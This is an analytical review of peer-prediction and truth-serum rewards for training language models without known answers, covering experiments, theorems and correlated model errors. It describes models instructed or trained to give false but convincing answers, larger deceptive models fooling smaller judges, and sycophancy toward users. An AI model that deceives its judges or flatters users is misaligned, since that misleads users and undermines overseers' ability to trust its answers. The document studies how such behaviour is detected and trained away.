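Neither theorem covers participants that lie together. The method also gives no reward for information that only one participant has if nobody else's answer reflects it, because reporting it doesn't help the expert predict the other answers. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues propose large and varied panels for both problems, but call these fixes "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

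### Recovering from deceptive training

To train a model on the scores, the program pairs the highest-scoring of the participants' answers to each question with the lowest-scoring. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. This training ignores how far apart the two scores were.

Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from seven existing tests, covering 85 subjects from mathematics to law. They turned them all into questions with free-form answers and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. The researchers instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers.

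The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers scored by the 135-million-parameter expert. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had no special training and was about a sixtieth of the model's size.

They compared this with a common alternative, in which a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10 and training uses pairs built from those ratings. Peer prediction with the tiny expert restored more accuracy than either a judge of the same size or one with 7 billion parameters.

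The experiment shows that training on a peer score can push a damaged model back towards correct answers. The same training had little effect on ordinary models, such as Llama, that had not first learned to deceive, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a peer score can improve a sound model. The damaged model had answered many of these questions correctly before, and it may have needed only a hint about which kind of answer to return to.

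The panel was also three-quarters honest. The researchers fixed the pairs before training on them, so the participants couldn't drift towards an easy shared answer while the expert kept rewarding them. This was a mild test of their conclusion that the method withstands optimisation pressure. Feng and colleagues' learners, by contrast, changed their behaviour in response to each other round after round, which can let shared answers take hold.

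### Why weaker experts did better

A judge does badly when the model it is rating is much stronger, because that model can fool it. In further tests, the researchers gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. The models being tested had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the models scoring them had between 135 million and 7 billion. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size ratio exceeded 100, and it tended to work better as the ratio grew.

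Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A less capable juror has to rely on the testimony, so she gains more when it is honest and is harmed more when it is false. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony.

The explanation is plausible, but a weak expert can also benefit from the source in a simpler way. A model that small can follow little of a physics argument, though it can predict that a second answer will probably repeat the first one's words and conclusions. If honest answers resemble each other and most of the panel is honest, the score could just measure how similar an answer is to the majority's.

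The researchers anticipated this objection and repeated the test with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They found similar trends. They also replaced the model instructed to lie with MisleadLM, which had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and weaker experts again did better. These checks make it unlikely that similarity to an honest majority fully explains the results.

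The trend is uneven, however. In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had half a billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion (worse than chance) and 74% with 7 billion. A developer couldn't have picked a good expert by size alone. The researchers recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which reintroduces some outside verification.

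### Where the scores follow accuracy

Llama's average peer prediction scores rose with model size, from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. The scores also tended to be higher in subjects where the models were more accurate, but this depended heavily on the subject. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that average scores rose exactly in line with average accuracy, and 0 would mean no relationship.

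| Subjects | Correlation between average score and average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may have more similar priors in scientific subjects, which would make the method more reliable there. The narrower categories probably contain few data points, so their figures are uncertain. The figures are also averages over many questions, so they can't show whether the right answer to a particular question outscored the wrong one.

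The researchers also calculated the correlation for individual answers, using participants with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the judge when the scoring model was small and worse when it was large. The best expert roughly matched a judge with 3 billion parameters, but a judge with 7 billion beat every expert.

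Qiu and colleagues argue that the correlations are low partly because the scores vary continuously while an answer is simply right or wrong. This mismatch does lower the highest possible correlation, but not by enough to explain these numbers. If scores followed a bell curve and the right answers made up the top half, the correlation would be about 0.80. The mismatch also can't explain the negative correlation for the 7-billion-parameter expert, whose scores slightly favoured wrong answers. Training a model on those scores could make it less accurate, and a developer couldn't tell without some correct answers to check against.

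### Panels where half the members deceive

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants in a panel of four Llama models. They ran the test with two experts, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM.

| Deceptive participants | Higher scores with the 7-billion expert | Higher scores with the 360-million expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest | Honest |
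| 2 of 4 | Deceptive | Honest |
| 3 of 4 | Deceptive | Mixed |

With the larger expert, the score stopped favouring honesty once half of the panel was deceptive. The score was more robust to deception with the smaller expert, consistent with the earlier trend.

The researchers then asked whether a single participant would gain by switching from deception to honesty while the others stayed as they were. With the smaller expert, it would gain overall, no matter how many of the others were deceptive. An equilibrium depends on this comparison, and the result is encouraging for a model that can work out how each answer would score. But the training pairs compare different participants' answers, so training depends on which participant scored higher. With a deceptive majority and the larger expert, the pairs would have taught the model to deceive.

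Honest mistakes by a panel could have the same effect as dishonesty. Qiu and colleagues opened their talk with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance test. A circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before returning to its starting point? Most people say 3, as did the people who set the test, but the answer is 4. Someone who understands why can usually guess that others will say 3, whereas someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. The talk uses this to explain why better-informed answers should be better predictors.

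The intuition holds only if the expert can make the same inference. Suppose three participants answer 3 and one answers 4, which is correct. An expert that had solved the puzzle could be shown the 4 and still predict that the others would answer 3. A weak expert shown the 4 will probably predict more 4s and be wrong about all three. The correct answer would then get the lowest score, and training would discourage it. A weaker expert therefore makes the scoring worse, which is the opposite of the juror effect.

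### From exam questions to forecasts

Measuring accuracy required questions with known answers, and none of the questions tested were forecasts, so the results leave open whether the method works on questions that require judgment. Models that reason well tend to agree on science problems, because a capable model can derive the answers. On a question about the distant future, they can reason equally well and still disagree, and background knowledge matters more. The weak results in the humanities and general knowledge therefore suggest that the method may do poorly on forecasts, although neither category closely resembles forecasting.

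The score also covers the whole text of an answer, and Qiu and colleagues note that the reasoning dominates the result because it makes up most of the words. That may help with a mathematics problem, where each step can be right or wrong. But two forecasts of human extinction could share nearly all their arguments and still give probabilities of 1% and 6%. Those numbers would be a few words out of several hundred, so the score would mostly reward a model for making familiar arguments in a familiar way.

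Scoring only the final probabilities would remove that problem but leave another. If every participant halved its probability before reporting it, the halved numbers would predict one another just as well as the originals. An expert that had adjusted to the change would give the same scores, so the reward would not push the forecasts back to the right level. This is a relabelling equilibrium for probabilities, a serious weakness when the organiser mainly wants to know how large a risk is. A developer could use resolved questions to correct the level, if the distortion were the same on the unresolved ones.

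No one appears to have published a test of the method on forecasting questions that have since resolved, or an independent replication of the original experiments.

In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), models rate each other's answers directly. The ratings closely followed accuracy on two tests with known answers, but the paper cautions that this result does not validate them on open-ended tasks. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues' method but uses the Bayesian truth serum to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear.

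## The Bayesian truth serum as a reinforcement learning reward

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear. Training on human ratings can cause it, because people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Serhii Mytsyk, Yiming Zhang and Vikram Krishnamurthy tried to remove this tendency by training with the Bayesian truth serum. Their method uses a single model in every role, whereas Qiu and colleagues needed several participants and an expert.

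### One model as a crowd

Suppose a user says that she comes from Erdenet and that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia, then asks whether the capital is Ulaanbaatar. The program samples 64 responses from the model. In each one, the model reasons about the question, answers true or false, and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The program then scores the responses against one another, without using the correct answer. It weights Prelec's two scores equally, so the rewards add up to zero.

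The rewards then go into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training makes a response more or less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model usually does on a prompt, while GRPO uses the group's average. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proved that, in the limit, this works as well as having a perfect estimate. Developers often sample many responses to each prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because the advantage depends entirely on comparisons within the group. GRPO therefore already produces the large group of answers to one question that the truth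 serum needs.

Using one model also satisfies the common prior assumption, since all 64 responses come from the same parameters and prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues treat each honest response as a random draw from the model's belief about the question. The draws differ because sampling leads to different chains of reasoning. Each response is partial evidence about the others, as one forecaster's research was evidence about her peers'. Some responses repeat the user's view regardless of the draw, and training aims to make these rarer.

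### Which answer the reward strengthens

Suppose 48 of the 64 responses say "true" and 16 follow the user and say "false". The table shows their total scores if all 64 make the same prediction.

| Predicted share of "true" | Score for "true" | Score for "false" | Answer that training strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.17 | −0.52 | "True" |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 90% | −0.27 | +0.82 | "False" |

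Training strengthens whichever answer is more common than predicted, which is the answer the surprisingly popular rule picks. When all the predictions are the same, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the surprise from the advantage, so "True" would have the same advantage, +0.58, whether the group had predicted 60% or 74%.

The last row shows how the serum can reward sycophancy. If the responses predict what an honest group would say, the 16 that follow the user are more common than predicted, so the serum rewards them. It penalizes them only when the predictions account for how many responses will follow the user.

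The predictions are also mismatched, because the prompt asks about "people on Earth" but the program compares the prediction with the group's own answers. This may have helped at first, because if the model expects people to know less geography than its own responses show, the correct answer will be more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues call the human percentage a proxy for the group's and say they did not verify that it is one.

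### Three theorems and a missing step

By the first theorem, an honest prediction maximises a response's expected reward, whatever answer the response gives. In a group of 64, a response's own answer counts towards the actual shares, which creates a small incentive to shift its prediction towards that answer. Its prediction also counts towards the group's average prediction, which creates an equally small incentive to shift it the other way. With equal weights on the two scores, these effects cancel exactly at any group size.

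According to the second theorem, an honest answer earns a higher reward on average than one that follows the user, if the group is large enough. When the other answers are all honest, an honest answer earns zero on average and one that follows the user earns less. The result also holds if every response follows the user with the same probability and all the predictions account for this. In that case, honest answers earn more than zero on average, and answers that follow the user earn less than zero.

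These averages are over many questions, and following the user can score higher than honesty on a single one. In the paper's example, the responses predict about 50% agreement with the user, whatever their own answer. If 90% of honest answers happen to agree with the user, following the user earns an information score of 0.59. If only 10% agree, it earns −1.61. Honesty earns 0.37 in both cases. When the two kinds of question are equally common, following the user averages −0.51. The exceptions do little harm, because they are questions on which the model already tends to share the user's view.

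The third theorem is that when all responses use the same rule for answering, no rule gives the group a higher information score than honesty. Always following the user gives a score of zero. With two possible answers, the only other rule that scores as well as honesty is always giving the opposite of the honest answer, which is the relabelling equilibrium.

All three theorems compare rewards for fixed ways of behaving. They don't prove that training makes the model less sycophantic, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge. The second theorem assumes that the predictions already allow for the group's sycophancy, but the model has to learn to do this during training. Until it does, training can make it more sycophantic, as in the last row of the table. The second and third theorems also describe very large groups, and Mytsyk and colleagues claim no guarantee for a group of 64.

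The paper predicts that sycophancy will rise at first, while the predictions adjust, and it did in four of the five runs that used some part of the serum. In one of these runs, which gave the information score double weight, the model changed its answer under pressure on 24% of the validation questions after 160 training questions, 31% after 480 and 7% after 960. Each version had only one run, so chance could explain the temporary rise.

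### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, both scores are zero for each one. The rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. A model that has reached this state on every question therefore stays there.

Mytsyk and colleagues contrast this with rewarding agreement, which gives a unanimous group a positive reward. The difference has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When every answer gets the same reward, the result is always zero, so a unanimous group provides no learning signal under either method.

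The two rewards treat the last dissenters differently. Suppose a group gives 63 answers of "false" and one of "true". Rewarding agreement always discourages the "true" answer. The serum discourages it if the group predicted that 5% of answers would be "true", because the actual share is only about 1.6%, but encourages it if the group predicted 1%. The serum therefore protects a minority answer only when the group underestimates how common that answer is.

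During training, the answers can become one-sided long before the predictions do. In one training group, 62 of the 63 readable responses rejected a stereotype about the people of Cape Verde. One of those 62 predicted that 57% of people would accept it, and another predicted 60%. If the rest made similar predictions, the majority's information score was about +0.9 and the dissenter's about −3.6. The majority was right, but the scores would have been the same if it had been wrong.

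Standard GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, which could slow a collapse. Mytsyk and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

The starting point still matters for the relabelling equilibrium, because a model that already follows instructions starts close to honesty. To reach full reversal, it would have to pass through mixtures of honest and reversed answers, which carry less information and receive lower rewards. This makes a gradual drift into reversal unlikely, though the argument again compares rewards and doesn't prove where training goes.

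### What changed after training

The researchers drafted 1,000 true/false questions with ChatGPT, on subjects from arithmetic to common myths, and checked them by hand. They trained on 800 and kept 100 for the final test. Their main model was SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. They asked the model each test question with and without the user's statement and counted how often its answer changed.

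SmolLM3 changed its answer on 23% of the test questions before training and on 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without pressure fell from 97% to 95%.

The researchers trained four other models of 3 to 4 billion parameters in the same way.

| Model | Changed answers, before | Changed answers, after | Accuracy under pressure, before | Accuracy under pressure, after |
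|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 23% | 4% | 80% | 93% |
| Phi-3 | 22% | 13% | 75% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 | 33% | 33% | 63% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 12% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 16% | 19% | 84% | 86% |

Three of the five models changed their answers about as often as before. Llama became more accurate under pressure, but its accuracy without pressure fell from 88% to 80%. Qwen3 had less room to improve. Each model had only one training run, and a difference of 3 percentage points is only three questions.

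A second test used five-turn conversations in which the user keeps pressing a view. All five models held their positions for longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them. But a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on two of the test's three parts. The test also counted an unreadable reply as giving in. SmolLM3's dialogues with unreadable replies fell from 50 out of 200 to 20, so better formatting accounts for some of its gain.

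Supervised training on correct answers did slightly better than the serum. One method trained SmolLM3 to answer each question correctly both with and without a user's opinion, and afterwards the model changed its answer on 1% of questions. Training with the serum took about eighty times as much computation, mainly because each step requires 64 new responses. The researchers recommend the serum where correct answers are scarce and computing power is plentiful. When they used GRPO to reward correct answers instead, SmolLM3 still changed 5% of its answers, so on this test rewarding the peer score worked as well as rewarding correct answers.

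Some of the errors that training removed may not have been deference. The paper reproduces four responses that gave the wrong true/false answer under pressure. In all four, the reasoning rejects the user's claim and then concludes "false", as if the question were whether the user was right. In the Mongolian example, the model works out that Erdenet isn't the capital and so answers "false" when asked about Ulaanbaatar. Training may have partly taught a small model to keep track of the question. That would be an improvement, but it would make the result weaker evidence about models that understand the question and defer to the user anyway.

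### Taking the reward apart

The researchers also trained SmolLM3 with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | Changed answers after training | Accuracy under pressure after training |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equally weighted | 4% | 93% |
| Both, prediction score doubled | 2% | 94% |
| Both, information score doubled | 9% | 90% |
| Prediction score only | 9% | 89% |
| Information score only | 47% | 49% |
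| Correctness only | 5% | 95% |

Training on the information score alone led to collapse. Without the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions accurate, so the standard for "surprisingly common" could drift. Accuracy under pressure on the validation questions fell from 76% after 160 training questions to 56% after 480. By 960, the model gave almost every question the same answer and was right about half the time, because half the correct answers were "true". A model that always gives the same answer never changes it under pressure, so the program's automatic selection rule chose this version as the least sycophantic.

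The full reward did not always prevent collapse. After 1,280 training questions, Phi-3 was 84% accurate under pressure and 88% accurate without it, but after 1,760 both figures had fallen to 49%. The reported Phi-3 results come from the earlier version, which the researchers picked by hand using the correct answers.

Someone without the correct answers could still notice a collapse here, because a model that gives the same answer to a hundred varied questions is plainly broken. A collapse would be harder to notice on a list of possible catastrophes, because a careful forecaster might call nearly all of them unlikely, as would a collapsed model.

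The prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full reward. The theory doesn't explain this, since that score ignores the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested guesses. One is that the prompt discourages simple agreement by stating that surprisingly common answers earn more. The other is that responses with the majority answer also tend to make better predictions. In the group of 48 "true" and 16 "false" responses, suppose those answering "true" predict that 80% of the group will answer "true", and those answering "false" predict 40%. The first prediction is much closer to the actual 75%, so rewarding predictions also reinforces "true". SmolLM3 was right on at least 69% of questions under pressure before training, so reinforcing the majority answer would usually have helped.

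### Peer Truth Serum

The researchers tried two other ways of scoring the group. The first was Witkowski and Parkes's small-group version of the serum, which should suit 64 responses better because its guarantee doesn't need a large group. It didn't help, as SmolLM3 changed 22% of its answers before training and 33% afterwards. The second used a fixed total budget, and the figure stayed at 22%.

The other was Peer Truth Serum, a scheme that asks for no predictions. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, designed it for people who report measurements or opinions. The organiser publishes a running record R of how common each answer has been and compares each person with one peer. If both give answer x, each receives

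C / R(x) − C,

where C is a positive constant. If their answers differ, each loses C. A match on a rare answer therefore pays more than a match on a common one.

In the rare-event example, suppose the record has settled at 35% "worrying" and 65% "reassuring", and C is 0.35. A match on "worrying" earns a reward of 0.65, and a match on "reassuring" earns 0.19. A worried forecaster's expected reward is 0.064 for honesty and -0.035 for lying. For a reassured forecaster, the figures are 0.019 and -0.035.

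For honesty to maximize a forecaster's expected reward, the record must be close to the forecasters' common prior. Her own finding must also raise her estimate of how common that finding is by a larger proportion than it raises her estimate for any other. The rare-event example meets this second condition. Faltings and colleagues allow people to revise their beliefs by different amounts, while Prelec's theorem does not. But a group can still increase its rewards by agreeing on an answer. If everyone switched to "worrying" while the record stood at 35%, each would receive 0.65.

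For the language model, the program kept a separate record for each question, based on the model's earlier answers. Peer Truth Serum reduced the share of changed answers from 22% to 7% and raised accuracy under pressure from 79% to 93%, about as much as the original serum did.

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the successful schemes worked because they give higher rewards for rarer answers. They say that the small-group version rewards a response for matching a peer's, whatever the answer, so it doesn't discourage a drift towards the user's view. Their rival explanation is that the small-group version's rewards are much noisier, because it scores each response using only two others, while the original serum uses all 64.

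The small-group version's failure counts against the rarity explanation, because on average this version, like the original serum, favours whichever answer is more common than the reference predicted. In the group of 48 and 16, with a prediction of 60%, its answer score averages 0.75 for "true" and 0.51 for "false". With a prediction of 90%, the averages are 0.75 and 0.81.

For much of its training, Peer Truth Serum also had no rare answers to reward. Each question's record started at half "true" and half "false", and each question came up once per pass through the 800. Throughout the first pass, the scheme therefore gave the same reward for a match on either answer, which is the same as simply rewarding agreement. Yet changed answers on the validation questions fell from 22% after 160 training questions to 7% after 960, and only the last 160 of those 960 questions had a record that included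 earlier answers.

Noise may still explain why the small-group version failed, but the number of peers can't be the only cause, since Peer Truth Serum uses just one. The size of the reward may matter too. During the first pass, a group split 48 to 16 would have given "true" an average advantage of 0.5 over "false" before GRPO rescaled the rewards. The small-group version gives "true" an advantage of 0.24 when the prediction is 60%, and individual scores vary about as much.

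A simpler possibility is that SmolLM3's majority answer was usually right, so any reward strong enough to reinforce it would have reduced sycophancy. The obvious comparison would be a reward for agreement throughout training, which the researchers did not test.

### The model's own belief

Even in theory, the serum draws out only what the model already believes. SmolLM3 was 97% accurate without pressure, so training it to answer according to its beliefs under pressure made its answers more accurate. If a model confidently believed something false, successful training would make it stick to the error when a user correctly objected. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve such errors.

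This matters more for forecasts than for questions about capital cities. A forecasting model might shift its estimate of AI risk towards the user's opinion. The serum might reduce this bias, though no one appears to have tested it on forecasts. But reducing the bias wouldn't make the model's underlying estimate better informed.

Sampling 6,400 responses instead of 64 wouldn't help either. It would measure the model's belief more precisely, but it would add no evidence about the event being forecast, because the responses differ only in how the model happened to reason on each attempt. They resemble a large group of people who have all read the same article and done no research of their own.

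## Panels of models and the errors they share

Samples from one model share all its systematic errors, so a developer might use different models as peers. If separately trained models make different errors, a panel of them could come close to the conditional independence that most peer scores assume. Two designs use such panels, but they treat the peers' answers very differently.

### Judges from different base models

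In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model, the generator, answers multiple-choice questions, and three others, the discriminators, judge its answers.

1. The generator answers eight questions. Each discriminator calls every answer "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing the other verdicts.
2. The program splits the questions into two sets. For each pair of discriminators, it counts how often both said "correct" (a), how often both said "incorrect" (d), and how often they disagreed in each direction (b and c).
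3. It calculates ad − bc for each set and multiplies the two results. A discriminator's reward is the sum of these products over its peers.
4. It shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards the verdicts that earned more, and runs the game for ten rounds.
5. The discriminators' majority verdict serves as feedback for the generator.

The reward is the determinant score that Kong proposed in 2019, which averages zero for a judge who always gives the same verdict. The game adjusts only the probabilities of the verdicts and answers, not the models' parameters.

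All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on school science questions (ARC), general academic questions (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The middle column gives the best result from four other ways of ranking answers, each followed by a majority vote.

| Test | Best single discriminator before | Best other method | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
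| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Most of the improvement came from weak judges catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, the two DeepSeek judges rose from 57% and 60% to about 86%, while the Qwen judge rose from 83% to 85%. The paper's table shows that Qwen started as the strongest judge on three of the four tests, although the paper's text describes it as the weakest at the start. On GPQA, the panel finished below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options.

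The determinant's contribution is unclear because none of the four comparison methods rewarded the same three discriminators simply for agreeing. That simpler reward might have improved the weaker judges just as much.

Chen and colleagues assume conditional independence and say that it holds naturally because the discriminators run separately. This stops the discriminators from copying one another's verdicts, but they may still have learned the same misconception. Two of the three were built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of those two was also the model that generated the answers being judged.

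On two of the eight sample questions printed in the paper, all three discriminators were wrong at first. After the game, all three were right on one of them. On the other, two still accepted a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behaviour, so the vote was still wrong.

### Learning from a joint answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, change the models themselves. (Shi Feng also led the 2022 proof about pairs of learners.) Three models answer a question in random order, each reading the answers before its own, and the last answer counts as the group's joint answer. For each earlier model, the program then calculates

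r = ln P(joint answer, given the question and the model's own answer) − ln P(joint answer, given the question alone),

using that model's own probabilities. This resembles the score from a small expert model, except that each model acts as its own expert. The program trains the model on its own answer with weight 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)), and trains the last model on the joint answer at full weight. It repeats this for five passes through the questions, reshuffling the order each time.

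The weights favour answers that predict the joint answer badly. An answer with r = 6 gets a weight of 0.12, and one with r = 0 gets 0.5. Feng and colleagues explain that a model already in line with the group should change less, and that a larger update pushes a misaligned model towards the group. But training on an answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, so the published formula most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the group worst. The gains may instead come from the peers' work, which every model except the first has read before writing the answer it trains on.

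The models were Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), and the tests were three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, alongside the results of two simpler methods. Each model trains on answers that won a majority vote in the first method and on its own answers in the second.

| Problems | Joint-answer method | Majority-vote answers | Own answers |
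|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | +3.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| MATH-500 (numerical answers) | +2.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Arithmetic word problems | +4.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

These gains are small but fairly consistent, since all three models improved on all three sets. The models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, though without the correct answers, so the results don't show how well the improvement carries over to new questions.

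The accompanying theory assumes that the joint answer starts better than any one model's and keeps improving as long as some model is right some of the time. Under its equations, every model would eventually become perfect, but in the experiments the gains levelled off after a few passes. The theory also leaves out the case that matters most here, in which the models share a mistake and the joint answer repeats it.

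### Rewarding the majority answer

A much simpler reward has produced much larger gains. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses to each question from a single model and treated the most common final answer as correct. Responses that gave that answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. *TTRL* then trained the model with GRPO on 32 of the responses.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
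|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

After training on majority answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were on average more accurate than the original model's majority vote on all the sets that Zuo and colleagues retested. On MATH-500, training on the majority answer worked nearly as well as training on the correct one. Some of the gain may have come from tidier responses. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the easiest MATH questions shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624.

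The rewards are often correct even when the majority answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only about 17% of its responses. If 10 of 64 responses agree on a wrong number and 50 others give different wrong numbers, those 50 correctly receive a reward of 0.

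On a yes/no question, such as whether an event will happen, all wrong responses agree, so if the majority is wrong, every reward is wrong too. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time, the majority of 64 samples will be wrong about three times in four, and training will usually lower the model's accuracy further. The results above fit this pattern, since the gains on GPQA, which has only four options, were small or negative, although GPQA also requires more specialised knowledge.

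Later papers describe the same failure in mathematics. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a case in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote each round. It proposes checking answers with outside tools before counting the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its method tracks the size of each question's majority and how often the leading answer changes, then intervenes during training. However, these two statistics cannot distinguish a large, stable majority that is right from one that is wrong.

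*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that counting only the most common answer discards information in the other responses, and that the majority can reflect a systematic bias. *Learning on the Job* (2025) found that training on practice tasks chosen for relevance beat training on the majority reward on most tests for two of the three models. In mathematics, practice followed by training on the majority answer gave the best results, perhaps because practice makes the majority right more often.

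### The arithmetic of copies

Different models would help if they had different sources of error. To see what happens when they don't, suppose several models answer yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" are equally often correct. Most of the models are copies that rely on the same source, which is right 70% of the time. Each copy gives the opposite of the source's answer 5% of the time, independently of the other models.

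A copy is right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Two copies agree when both repeat the source's answer or both give the opposite one, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

A better model, with a separate source that is right 80% of the time, would agree with a copy when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608. A reward for agreement therefore gives a copy an average of 0.905 when it is compared with another copy, but gives the more accurate model only 0.608. If the less accurate models had independent errors, they would agree with one another only 56.5% of the time, and the better model would receive a higher average reward than they did.

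Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because copies agree far more on the same question than on different ones. Their answers to each question match, right or wrong, because they come from the same source. The table gives average scores under several schemes.

| Score | Copy, scored against a copy | Better model, scored against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.905 | 0.608 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.405 | 0.108 |
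| Mutual information | 0.379 | 0.024 |
| Determinant score on four questions | 0.164 | 0.012 |
| Truth serum's information score, in a large group of copies | +0.115 | −0.187 |
| Accuracy against the truth | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Every peer score in the table ranks a copy above the better model. The determinant score used in the peer elicitation game gives a copy 14 times the better model's score, a larger gap than any other positive score except mutual information. Surrogate scoring also fails, since it would estimate that each copy is right 95% of the time and the better model only 62%.

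The scores would also train the better model to be less accurate. Suppose it has access to both sources. If it reports its own source's answer, it is right 80% of the time and agrees with a copy 60.8% of the time. If it switches to the shared source, it is right only 70% of the time but agrees with a copy 95% of the time. Morris and Shin's players put too much weight on public information for the same reason.

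Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this ranking error in real models. They graded models against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because their mistakes counted as correct when the judge had made the same ones. It also underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for being right where the judge was wrong.

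### How often models make the same mistake

Real models make correlated but not identical errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 13% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

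More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. This is awkward for a developer, who would want the most accurate models on the panel.

Shared errors can cancel out the benefit of a large panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of 15 would be right 95% of the time even on yes/no questions that each model got right only 70% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions,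 but counting votes couldn't identify which one.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these shared errors by giving models strings of 32 random characters followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge could not explain any agreement. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models evidently share habits of answering as well as facts and misconceptions, although a preference for one letter is a much simpler habit than a mistaken view of nuclear risk.

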